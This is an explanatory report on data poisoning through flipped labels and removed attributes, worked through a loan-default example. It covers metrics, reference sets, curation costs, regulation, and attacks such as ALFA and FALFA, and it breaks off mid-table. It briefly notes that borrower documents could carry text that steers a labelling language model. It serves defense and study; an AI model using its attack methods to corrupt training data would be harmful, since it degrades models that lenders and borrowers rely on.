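# Flipped Labels and Removed Attributes in Training Data: Effects on Metrics and Model Selection, and How to Detect Them

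## What labels, attributes and evaluation sets are, and how they can be corrupted

In supervised machine learning, a program fits a model to past examples with known answers so that the model can predict the answers for new cases. Lenders use it to predict which borrowers will fail to repay, and email providers use it to sort spam. A person who can alter the examples can therefore alter the model without touching its code. Changing some of the recorded answers or removing some of the recorded information takes little technical skill.

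Researchers usually treat deliberate corruption of this kind as data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a data poisoning attack as one in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The definition does not mention omitting data, which can also damage a model.

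### The loan example

A lender has a table of 10,000 past loans and wants a model that predicts default, or failure to repay. Each row of the table is a record of one loan. Of the 10,000 loans, 1,000 (10%) ended in default and 9,000 were repaid. This outcome is the label, which is the answer recorded for each training example that the model learns to predict. The other four columns hold attributes, also called features, which are properties of the loan or the borrower: type of employment, yearly income, loan amount and number of earlier missed payments.

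The lender shuffles the records and splits them into a training set of 6,000, a validation set of 2,000 and a test set of 2,000. The training program fits each candidate model to the training set. The lender's analysts then choose among the candidate models and settings by comparing their scores on the validation set. This is called model selection, and it can also include choosing when to stop training. The analysts use the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new loans. The validation and test sets together are called the evaluation sets.

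The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, makes the same distinctions in law. It defines training data as data for fitting the parameters a system learns, validation data as data for evaluating the trained system and tuning the settings it does not learn, and testing data as data for independently evaluating the system before it goes on the market.

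### How the lender scores a model

Suppose each set keeps the 10% default rate, so the test set holds 200 defaults and 1,800 repaid loans. A candidate model flags 250 of these loans as likely defaults. It is right about 120 (true positives) and wrong about 130 (false positives). It misses 80 defaults (false negatives) and correctly passes 1,670 repaid loans (true negatives). The table compares this model with a useless one that never flags a loan. The definitions follow *Metrics and scoring* in the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library.

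| Metric | What it measures | Candidate model | Model that flags nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that are correct | 1,790 / 2,000 = 89.5% | 1,800 / 2,000 = 90% |
| Precision | Share of flagged loans that are defaults | 120 / 250 = 48% | undefined, since it flags no loan |
| Recall | Share of defaults that the model flags | 120 / 200 = 60% | 0% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 240 / 450 = 53.3% | 0% |
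| Balanced accuracy | Average of the share of defaults and the share of repaid loans that the model gets right | (60% + 92.8%) / 2 = 76.4% | (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50% |

In the F1 formula, TP, FP and FN stand for the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

The useless model has higher accuracy because nine in ten loans are repaid. For this reason, Google advises developers against using accuracy for imbalanced datasets, in which one class is much rarer than the other.

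All five metrics depend on a threshold, the score above which the lender treats a loan as a likely default, but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of repaid loans that the model wrongly flags at each threshold. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen default receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repaid loan, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

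All these formulas use the label column to determine which loans defaulted and which were repaid. If that column is wrong, the score measures agreement with wrong labels.

### Flipped labels and removed attributes

Label flipping means deliberately changing the labels of some records while leaving their attributes unchanged. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attack methods, defines label modification the same way and gives label flipping as the typical example. Vassilev and colleagues use "label flipping" slightly more broadly, to include newly generated examples with wrong labels.

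*Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) describes label flips with three variables. For loan *i*, *y* is the true label and *ỹ* is the recorded one, with 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. The flip, *u*, is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. Then *ỹ* = *y* ⊕ *u*, where ⊕ means "change the label if *u* is 1". It is also true that *y* = *ỹ* ⊕ *u*, so a lender who knew every *u* could restore every label. In practice the lender doesn't know which labels were flipped, and many different lists of flips are compatible with the same file. The flip rate is the share of labels in the dataset that were flipped, so 300 flipped labels among the 10,000 loans give a flip rate of 3%.

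Attribute removal takes information away and leaves the remaining labels true. It has three forms:

- Column removal deletes one attribute from every record.
- Selective blanking deletes the value of an attribute in chosen records only.
- Group removal drops the records that share a certain attribute value.

The next table shows one loan record before any change and then after each kind of corruption, applied separately.

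| State of the record | Employment | Income | Loan amount | Missed payments | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | self-employed | $31,000 | $12,000 | 3 | default |
| After label flipping | self-employed | $31,000 | $12,000 | 3 | **repaid** |
| After removal of the missed-payments column | self-employed | $31,000 | $12,000 | **no such column** | default |
| After selective blanking of income | self-employed | **blank** | $12,000 | 3 | default |
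| After removal of the self-employed group | **no record** | | | | |

A flipped label looks like any other label, while a blank value is visible to anyone who opens the file. A checker can notice a missing column only by knowing which columns the table should have, and a missing group only by knowing who the table should include.

Removal also evades cryptographic signing, a safeguard that stops most tampering. If the source signs its data, an auditor can detect any value changed since, but after a removal every remaining value is still genuine. *Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) presents attacks for this setting, in which the adversary can only withhold part of the true data. The adversary in *Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024) works under the same restriction and can see the whole dataset and hide any cell, but cannot add a record.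 In *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (2021), the attacker omits whole records, chosen so that the model misclassifies one particular case with a negligible effect on accuracy. Group removal is cruder, since it needs only a filter on one column.

### Accident, attack and what lies outside the subject

Wrong labels and missing values are common even without an attacker. A clerk mistypes an outcome, or a data import drops a field. Vassilev and colleagues leave such accidents out of their taxonomy, which covers only adversarial use. Someone checking a dataset cannot separate accidents from attacks so easily, because the resulting files may look the same.

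Accidental and deliberate label errors differ in who or what selects the records. Suppose that 300 labels in the loan table are wrong. If careless typing caused the errors, they fall on defaults and repaid loans in proportion to how common each is, so about 30 of them will be on defaults. An attacker can instead flip the labels of 300 defaults by self-employed borrowers. The flip rate is 3% in both cases, but in the second the model learns to underestimate the default risk of self-employed borrowers.

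Learning theory formalizes this contrast. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares two models of corruption in which chance sets the number of bad examples. Under "malicious" noise, chance also determines which examples the adversary may corrupt. Under "nasty" noise, the adversary chooses them, which makes it the more demanding model for a learning program. A suspicious pattern does not prove intent, however, because accounting software that mishandles irregular payments could unintentionally mislabel self-employed borrowers just as selectively.

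This report does not cover some related attacks. An attacker may insert invented records, make small changes to attribute values while keeping the labels correct, or plant a backdoor, which is a hidden pattern that makes the model misbehave whenever it appears in a new case. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, separate backdoors from attacks on training alone, because a backdoor also requires the attacker to place the pattern in the inputs after deployment. Flipping labels or removing attributes requires access only to the dataset. The categories can overlap, since Zhao and colleagues describe one method that creates a backdoor by changing only labels.

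### Which labels are wrong

A flip rate measures how many labels are wrong, but not where they are. Researchers describe where errors are likely to occur using noise models, which specify the probability that a given label is wrong. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) sorts these models by what information that probability may depend on.

The simplest is symmetric noise, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong. Under class-conditional noise the chance depends only on the true class, not on the other attributes. In the loan example, suppose that the lender's software records 20% of defaults as repaid, because payments from a debt collector look like payments from the borrower. It also records 1% of repaid loans as defaults, because some final instalments arrive late. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026)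 arranges such rates in a matrix with one row for each true class:

| True outcome | Chance of the label "default" | Chance of the label "repaid" |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 80% | 20% |
| Repaid | 1% | 99% |

With these rates, 200 defaults and 90 repaid loans carry the wrong label, a flip rate of 2.9%. The file shows 890 defaults instead of the true 1,000. Symmetric noise at the same 2.9% would flip about 29 defaults and 261 repaid loans, and the file would show about 1,232 defaults. The same flip rate can therefore make default look either rarer or more common than it is. Noise is one-sided when errors run in only one direction, for instance when some defaults are recorded as "repaid" but never the reverse.

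Class-conditional noise is easy to analyze mathematically because, with two classes, two numbers describe it completely. But it assumes that among borrowers who default, the self-employed are as likely to have a wrong label as the salaried. If the chance of a wrong label also depends on the attributes, the noise is instance-dependent. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* describes this kind of noise as common in practice, and an attacker who targets one kind of borrower also produces it.

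### Why values are missing

Statisticians similarly classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. The incomes in the loan table can illustrate each type.

Values are missing completely at random if the chance of a blank depends on nothing in the data. For example, a storage fault might erase the income field in one record out of fifty, regardless of who the borrower is. The lender loses some information, but the remaining incomes are still a fair sample.

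Values are called "missing at random", misleadingly, if the chance of a blank depends only on data recorded in the table. Suppose staff often skip the income question for loans under $5,000, whatever the borrower earns. Small loans then have more missing incomes, but the recorded incomes for other small loans are a good basis for estimating them.

Values are missing not at random when the chance of a blank depends on the hidden value itself or on something else unrecorded. The standard example is borrowers with low incomes who prefer not to state them, which makes the average recorded income too high. Suppose 10,000 borrowers have an average income of $40,000, and 1,000 of them, with an average of $16,000, leave the field empty. The average of the remaining 9,000 is about $42,700. Many analysts would use imputation, which fills in missing values with estimates such as the column's mean. Using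 the mean would assign each of the 1,000 borrowers an income of $42,700, on average nearly $27,000 too much.

The lender generally cannot tell from the table which kind of missingness it has, because the values it would need to check are missing. Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues exploit this in their attack. They also cite a textbook's claim that 99% of analysts assume, directly or indirectly, that values are missing at random. An attacker who can read the incomes before deleting them can make that assumption false. Discarding every record that has a blank, a practice called complete-case analysis, does not help either. If the attacker has blanked the incomes of self-employed defaulters, discarding those records removes that group from the data.

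### Where the corruption sits

What the lender can learn from its scores depends on which of the three sets the corruption has reached.

*Only the training set is corrupted.* The lender might buy extra training records from a data vendor but use its own checked loans for validation and testing. The model may be worse, but the evaluation labels are sound, so the scores reflect any damage the chosen metric can measure. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning which degrades a whole model is usually detectable from standard metrics. This holds only if the evaluation data are trustworthy.

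*Only the evaluation sets are corrupted.* This can happen when a contractor labels the validation and test loans separately from the training loans. The candidate models are unaffected, but their scores are wrong, so model selection may pick the wrong candidate.

*All the sets come from one corrupted pool.* The lender receives a single file, shuffles it and splits it, as in the loan example. If 300 defaults in the file are labeled "repaid", about 180 of them end up in the training set and about 60 in each evaluation set. The model learns from these errors, and the evaluation counts the same kind of error as a correct answer. Holding back the test set does not prevent this, because the corruption came before the split. The AI Act's definitions do not require validation data from a separate source, and they allow the validation set to be part of the training set.

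In this last situation the lender needs a reference set, which is a small representative sample whose labels and attributes someone has independently checked against loan contracts and payment histories rather than the file itself. Assembling this set is part of curation, which means collecting, checking, cleaning and documenting a dataset before training.

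## What a representative dataset costs and who handles it

A reference set is useful only if it is representative, but people use that word in two senses that call for different samples. A sample can match the population, so that contract workers, for example, make up the same share of the sample as of the lender's borrowers. Or it can include enough records from every group to measure how well the model works for each one.

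Both also depend on which population the lender wants the data to represent. The lender knows outcomes only for the loans it granted, so its 10,000 records can represent past borrowers but not the applicants it turned down. A model that screens all applicants will be used on people unlike anyone in the table, even if the table's labels are accurate.

### How many records each group needs

Suppose that 12% of the lender's borrowers are contract workers and 2% are seasonal workers. The lender wants to know the model's accuracy for each group to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the number of records is

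*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the expected accuracy, *d* is the margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.90 and *d* = 0.03, *n* comes to about 385. The formula contains no term for how common the group is, so a rare group needs as many records as a common one. Random sampling supplies far fewer of them.

| Group | Share of borrowers | Loans in a random test set of 2,000 | Margin of error for an accuracy near 90% | Random sample that yields 385 from the group on average |
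|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other borrowers | 86% | 1,720 | ±1.4 points | 448 |
| Contract workers | 12% | 240 | ±3.8 points | 3,209 |
| Seasonal workers | 2% | 40 | ±9.3 points | 19,250 |

The last column gives averages, so about half of such samples would contain fewer than 385 loans from the group. To be 95% sure of getting 385, the lender would need to sample about 3,470 loans for the contract worker group and 20,900 for the seasonal worker group. Its table has only 10,000 loans, of which about 200 went to seasonal workers.

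Recall needs still more data, because only defaults count towards it. Measuring a recall near 60% to within 3 points takes about 1,025 defaults. If contract workers default at the overall rate of 10%, the lender would have to check 10,250 loans to contract workers, or about 85,000 loans if it samples at random. Few lenders could check that many, so the recall figure for a small group usually has a wide margin of error.

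The lender can save most of this effort by sampling each group separately. Taking 385 loans from each of the three groups requires 1,155 loans. But the lender must then know each borrower's group before it samples, and the pooled score no longer measures the model's overall accuracy. Suppose the model is right for 70% of seasonal workers, 85% of contract workers and 91% of everyone else. The equal sample gives an accuracy of 82%, but the accuracy across all the lender's business is 89.9%. Weighting each group by its share of borrowers corrects the figure, but the estimate from 1,155 loans is then only about as precise as one from 510 loans drawn at random.

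### What the money pays for

Few dataset builders publish their costs, but Sony AI did for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Developers use it to test whether image models work equally well for different people. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team bought 28,703 images from three data vendors for nearly $308,500, an average of $10.75 each. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. These sums exclude the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers over two to three years. The team published only 10,318 of the images, so each published image cost about $30 in vendor fees, or $74 including the $450,000.

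Pictures without people can be much cheaper. Xiang and colleagues cite GeoDE, a set of 61,940 images that cost $1.08 each, a figure that also excludes researchers' time.

Neither price is for a loan record, but together they give a rough range. The next table uses them as the price of one judgment, meaning one annotator's decision about one record, and assumes three annotators per record.

| Sampling plan | Records | Judgments | Cost at $1.08 per judgment | Cost at $10.75 per judgment |
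|---|---|---|---|---|
| 385 from each of three groups | 1,155 | 3,465 | $3,700 | $37,200 |
| Random sample with about 385 contract workers | 3,209 | 9,627 | $10,400 | $103,500 |
| Random sample with about 385 seasonal workers | 19,250 | 57,750 | $62,400 | $620,800 |

Recruitment is one reason for FHIBE's higher price. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, report that Sony assessed ten vendors, ran a trial with six and selected four. The work involved 296 annotators and 184 quality-assurance workers. The specification called for roughly equal numbers of people in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but the final dataset has fewer older people and more people of African and Asian ancestry than planned.

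Finer groups are even smaller. Xiang and colleagues count 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each. With nine images, an accuracy near 90% can be estimated only to within about 20 percentage points. The real margin is wider, because this calculation treats the images as independent, and the main subjects submitted six photographs each on average.

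Consent was another large expense. The team discarded 5,855 images, a fifth of those it had bought, because of problems with consent or copyright forms. Anyone in the dataset can also withdraw after publication and keep the payment. Sony then issues an updated version without that person's images and tells users to delete the old one. Without a record of withdrawals, someone who later checks a copy can't tell a legitimate deletion from group removal.

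Paying extra for images of hard-to-find groups can attract fraud. Vendors offered more money for images of older people, for example, which gave dishonest contributors a reason to submit photographs of strangers. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because they suspected that the submitter was not the person pictured. The removed images were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin and people with ancestry in Europe, the Americas or Oceania. The researchers can only speculate about the contributors' motives, but removing the images reduced the already small share of older people in the dataset. A curator should therefore compare group shares before and after every cleaning step.

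When labels require expert knowledge, the experts' time limits how many they can check. The US National Institutes of Health released a collection of 112,000 chest radiographs. Software had labelled them by extracting diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and it made mistakes. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) describes two attempts to correct the labels. In a project led by Google Health, expert radiologists reviewed the labels of 4,500 images, about 4% of the collection. For a competition run by the Radiological Society of North America, annotators relabelled 30,000 randomly selected images, or about 27%. Most of the collection therefore kept its automatic labels.

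Difficult cases also need more than one opinion. FHIBE's team had each vendor annotate the same 70 images three times. For attributes such as hair type, annotations from the same vendor agreed more than 80% of the time, but those from different vendors agreed only about 70%. Suppose two loan officers agree on 70% of records and a third settles the rest. Each record then takes an average of 2.3 judgments instead of three, with the same majority result. If each officer is wrong on 10% of records, independently of the others, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. In practice, officers often make the same mistakes because they are confused by the same payment histories, so the true error rate is likely to be higher.

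### How cheaper sources let outsiders in

These costs encourage builders to use data that other people have already collected or labelled. Zhao and colleagues list open datasets, web scraping and third-party vendors as ways poisoned data enters during collection. Each route also gives someone a chance to remove data.

| Source | Who can change labels | Who can remove attributes or records |
|---|---|---|
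| Outsourced annotation | Annotators and the contractor's quality checkers | The contractor, by returning fewer records or columns than it received |
| Scraped web pages | People who own or edit the pages | The same people, by deleting content before the scraper arrives |
| User feedback | Anyone who can open an account | Users, by not reporting some kinds of case |
| Reused datasets | Earlier curators and whoever hosts the copy | The same people, often without leaving a record of the deletion |

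An annotation contractor's staff can flip labels without breaking into anything, since assigning labels is their job. FHIBE makes such changes traceable by attaching to every annotation an identifier for the person who made or checked it. When a quality checker disagreed with a subject's own description, the checker added a second answer and left the first in place. A lender could require the same records from its contractor and use them to look for an annotator who marks unusually few loans as defaults.

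*Scraped data.* Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and the sites can later change owners. In split-view poisoning, an attacker takes over an expired domain on the list and replaces its content, so everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's version. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so the snapshot includes the edit before volunteers can reverse it. An attacker can use either technique to plant false content or delete true content. CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework* reports that security agencies warned of both in 2025.

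Gmail's spam filter is the best documented case of using user feedback as labels. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explained in *The War Against Spam* that the filter learned partly from users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Many users rarely or never click these buttons. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it could enter the training data as legitimate mail. Google engineers used rules of thumb to reduce this problem, which exists even without an attacker.

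Spammers then flipped labels on purpose, using only ordinary access to the service. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", and that Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not report how far the filter's decisions shifted, so we can't tell from this account how well the attacks worked.

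He recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute and comparing every new filter with the previous one before launch. The lender could apply the same rules to loan brokers who report the outcomes of loans they arranged. A broker who supplies half of the records labeled "repaid" can do far more damage than one who supplies 2%.

Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 earlier image datasets and found that seven well-known ones had been revoked by their authors. They warn that retracted datasets continue to circulate in derivative forms. A correction to the original may therefore never reach someone who downloaded an altered copy from another site.

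Known incidents give little idea of how common these attacks are. INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies, lists four prominent cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, a 2018 research study on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, and attacks in 2023 involving Wikipedia and the LAION image collection. None involves a company's financial records. Attacks on such records may be rare, but companies also have little reason to publicize them, and a lender that does not look for flipped labels will not find any. INSS also argues that these attacks are often easier to mount than conventional cyber operations, because an attacker can succeed just by placing corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it.

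### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on this problem. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addresses the guidance especially to defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but most of the advice applies equally to a lender.

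The NSA guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025), adopts the six stages of an AI system's life from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk management framework. It lists maliciously modified data as a risk at every stage from collection onward. Tables like the lender's are known targets, since NIST (2025) cites poisoning attacks on models that use tabular data in healthcare and business.

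The agencies recommend that buyers check a dataset before accepting it and sign it digitally on arrival, and that anyone who later changes the data sign the revision. The agencies also recommend a signed database where people can add entries but not alter old ones. If a clerk changes a loan from "default" to "repaid", the database keeps both versions and the clerk's signature. The lender can then list every label that has changed since the data arrived and restore the earlier ones.

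A hash is a short code computed from the contents of the whole file. Any deletion changes it, so it reveals attribute removal, which signatures on individual values do not. But a hash can only reveal changes made after the lender computes it. If a vendor left out seasonal workers before delivery, the lender would sign an incomplete file.

Two other recommendations concern outside data. User feedback that enters a model should receive the same protection as the original training data, which would cover the kind of abuse Bursztein described. Buyers should also consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data. The word "known" limits the certificate's value, because a vendor that never checked its labels could honestly sign it.

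The EU's AI Act makes some of this advice law. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems trained on data, which include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. Providers must use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Providers must examine the data for likely biases and gaps, and manage their origin, collection, labelling and cleaning appropriately. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

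Article 10 sets no minimum number of records per group and no maximum flip rate. A lender could use the sample-size calculations above and the results of label checks as evidence that its data are "sufficiently" representative and as free of errors as possible, but the article does not guarantee that a regulator will accept them.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postpones the high-risk rules. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

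### How to build a reference set

The lender should draw its reference set from a source other than the file it wants to check. If someone has deleted all seasonal workers from the file, no sample from that file will include them. The lender's accounting system records every payment the lender has made to a borrower, so it provides an independent list of loans. Reviewers can select loans from that list, look for them in the dataset, and report any that are missing.

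The number of loans to select depends on what the lender wants to measure. As before, it needs 385 loans per group to measure accuracy to within 3 points. It needs about 1,120 randomly selected loans to estimate a flip rate near 3% to within 1 point. If reviewers find no wrong labels in a smaller random sample of 300 loans, the lender can still be 95% confident that the flip rate is below about 1%.

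Reviewers should check both loans recorded as defaults and loans recorded as repaid. In the earlier example of class-conditional noise, 90 of the 890 recorded defaults and 200 of the 9,110 loans recorded as repaid had the wrong label. Reviewers who checked 300 loans from each group would find about 30 errors among the recorded defaults and 7 among the loans recorded as repaid. A lender that checked only recorded defaults would find the larger error rate but miss all 200 defaults recorded as repaid.

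Before the review starts, the lender needs a written definition of default, for example a payment more than 90 days late. FHIBE's team had to give its vendors examples and extra guidance for several labels that the vendors found ambiguous. Two reviewers then read each loan's contract and payment history separately, without seeing the dataset's label, because a reviewer who sees "repaid" first may accept it too easily. A third reviewer settles disagreements, and the lender keeps all the individual answers, since frequent disagreement about one kind of loan may mean the definition is poor. The reviewers should also check attributes such as income and employment against the original documents, so that the lender can use the reference set to find blanked values as well as flipped labels.

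Loans that the lender uses to score the model must stay out of training, so the lender faces a difficult choice when a group is small. If all 200 loans to seasonal workers went into the reference set, none would be left for training. The lender might reserve 100 of them and accept a margin of about 6 points. Adding 385 loans from each of the other two groups brings the reference set to 870. At 2.3 judgments per loan and ten minutes per judgment, the review takes about 330 working hours.

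The people who prepare the training data should not be able to edit the reference set, and the lender should store its hash separately. Bursztein describes a similar safeguard, a "golden dataset" of normal content and known attacks that a new classifier must classify accurately before launch. Loans from five years ago may not represent current borrowers, so the lender needs to add newly checked loans to the reference set regularly.

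The lender can also use a small random check to estimate how many problems an earlier cleaning step missed. After FHIBE's team had removed suspicious images, 2,017 people remained in the dataset. A specialist randomly selected 400 of them, searched for their photographs online, and found those of 14 people. The team removed these 14 people too, and estimated that about 3.5% of the subjects were suspicious, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. The check cost a fifth as much as searching for everyone would have, but it left any suspicious images of the other 1,617 people in the dataset.

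To correct labels across a large dataset, the lender would do better to start with the records most likely to be wrong. Bernhardt and colleagues developed a method for ranking them. Records for a reference set need to be chosen at random within each group, because a sample of suspicious records would greatly overstate the flip rate.

### Synthetic records and labels from language models

When real records are scarce, a program can generate synthetic data that resembles them. The lender could train a generator on its 200 loans to seasonal workers and produce thousands more within minutes. The new records may help a model learn about a rare group and can reduce the need to share personal information, but they contain no additional evidence about how seasonal workers repay loans. If the lender tests its model on 385 synthetic loans made from 40 real ones, the formula will give a margin of 3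 points, but the real uncertainty will still be at least as large as with the 40 loans.

A generator also copies the defects of its source. If an attacker has relabelled the defaults of seasonal workers as "repaid", the generator will produce more records of seasonal workers who appear to repay, and each false label will influence many new records. If the source contains no seasonal workers, the generator has no examples to base realistic ones on. Xiang and colleagues make a related criticism of synthetic data in benchmarks for models that combine images and text, which is that the data fail to capture the nuances of real situations. The lender can reasonably train on synthetic loans if it tests the model on real ones, but synthetic loans cannot replace a reference set.

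Language models are a cheap alternative to human annotators. A lender could use one to determine from each payment history whether the borrower defaulted, and so label the whole table instead of a sample. However, the model's errors follow a pattern. If it misinterprets how debt collectors report payments, it will make the same mistake on every affected loan. Three labels from the same model are not independent, so the 2.8% error rate calculated for three loan officers does not apply. The model's provider also becomes another outsider with influence over the labels, and a borrower's documents might contain text that causes the model to assign the wrong label.

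Automatic tools have caused such problems before. The NIH radiographs needed expert review because software had extracted their labels. Xiang and colleagues report that when FHIBE's team searched automatically for images copied from the web, 62% of the matches were false positives, for example because two photographs showed the same landmark. Human reviewers had to supplement the search. These tools were not modern language models, so their error rates do not apply to the lender's model. The lender can measure its own model's errors by having it label the reference set and comparing its labels with the reviewers', separately for defaults, repaid loans and each group of borrowers.

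## How flipped labels change a trained model

The lender can estimate its flip rate from a reference set, but how much the flipped labels harm the model also depends on which labels are wrong. To isolate this effect, suppose the lender tests its model on correct labels, as most researchers in this field do, so that a lower score means a worse model.

### Seven flips among 40 borrowers

Suppose the training set contains 40 self-employed borrowers with three earlier missed payments and similar incomes and loan amounts. Of these, 26 defaulted and 14 repaid. The model cannot tell the borrowers apart, so it predicts default for all 40 and is right for 65% of them.

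An attacker flips seven of the 26 defaults to "repaid", changing about 0.1% of the 6,000 training labels. The file then has 19 defaults and 21 repaid loans, so the model predicts repayment for all 40 borrowers and for every new applicant like them. These predictions are right only 35% of the time.

Random errors have much less effect. Flipping seven of the 40 labels at random (17.5%) leaves, on average, about 24 defaults and 16 repaid loans, so the prediction stays the same. It reverses only if all seven flips fall on defaults, which happens about once in 28 tries. Random errors at the same rate across the whole training set would mislabel 1,050 loans and still usually leave the prediction for these 40 unchanged.

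The same holds for groups of any size. If *p* is the true share of defaults in a group and every label has the same chance *r* of being wrong, the expected share of recorded defaults is

*q* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = ½ + (1 − 2*r*)(*p* − ½)

As long as *r* is below 50%, *q* is on the same side of ½ as *p*. Random flips therefore shrink the majority but don't reverse it, except by chance in a small group. To be as sure of the majority as before, the lender needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*r*)² times as many records, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%.

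Random flips can still do harm when the lender uses a threshold other than 50%. Suppose it rejects applicants whose estimated risk of default is above 20%. If 20% of labels were flipped at random, a group with a true risk of 10% would appear to have a risk of 26%, and the lender would reject everyone in it.

### Choosing flips as an optimization problem

An attacker who can afford *B* flips wants the set of flips that leads to the worst model. With *u* again standing for the list of flips, this amounts to two nested problems:

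- Outer problem: choose *u*, with at most *B* flips, to maximize *L*(correct data, *w*(*u*)).
- Inner problem: find *w*(*u*), the parameters that minimize *L*(training data with labels *y* ⊕ *u*, *w*).

Here *w* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *L* is the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The lender solves the inner problem whenever it trains a model, and the attacker has to anticipate the result. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) treats this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. The attacker in that paper adds records instead of flipping labels, but both problems have the same nested structure.

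Exact search is infeasible for all but tiny datasets. There are about 18.6 million ways to flip seven labels out of 40, and about 4 × 10¹⁴⁴ ways to flip 60 out of 6,000. The attacker would have to train a new model to evaluate each one. The attacker also can't rate the flips one at a time and add up their effects, because the effect of one flip can depend on the others. In the group of 40, six flips produce a tie at 20 to 20, and the seventh reverses the prediction for everyone.

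Attackers therefore use approximations. Some hold the model fixed while choosing which labels to flip, then retrain it and choose again. Others calculate how a small change in the data would change the model's parameters. These methods find damaging flips but seldom provably the worst ones, so the damage researchers measure is a lower limit on what an attacker with the same budget and knowledge could do.

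The attacker also lacks the lender's test data and usually has to assume that it resembles the training data, which is reasonable when both come from the same shuffled file.

### From support vector machines to FALFA

Early research focused on the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Only the records close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, called support vectors, determine its position. Flipping a record's label usually puts the record on the wrong side, which makes it a support vector. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* identifies this dependence on a subset of the records as a security risk.

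Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, studied random and adversarial flips and proposed a correction to make SVMs more robust. According to Lu and colleagues, the experiments used toy data and flip rates of up to 40%. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, framed the attack as a search for the most damaging flips within a budget. Their method, ALFA, significantly degraded SVMs. Members of both groups later collaborated on *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2014), which tested several heuristic attacks on linear and non-linear SVMs, with synthetic and real data.

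The study closest to the lender's situation is more recent. Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, present an attack called FALFA and test it on ten tables of real data. Their attacker can read the training set and knows what type of model the victim will train, but can change only labels. FALFA looks for labels *y*′ that minimize

*L*(*f*′, *y*′) − *L*(*f*, *y*′)

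where *f* is a model trained on the original labels and *f*′ is one trained on the flipped labels. The best flips are therefore easy for the new model to fit but badly wrong by the standards of the original model. For a fixed pair of models, changing one label changes this difference by a fixed amount, whatever the other labels are. That turns the choice into a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly. The attack then retrains *f*′ and repeats the process, and on average it settled after two rounds.

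Chang and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, either at random or with FALFA, and trained a neural network with two hidden layers. The table gives the drop in test accuracy for five of the datasets and for all ten together. The clean accuracies are averages over the classifiers in the study.

| Dataset | Training records | Clean accuracy | Loss from random flips | Loss from FALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
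| Australian (credit card applications) | 552 | 81.9% | 0.7 points | 8.3 points |
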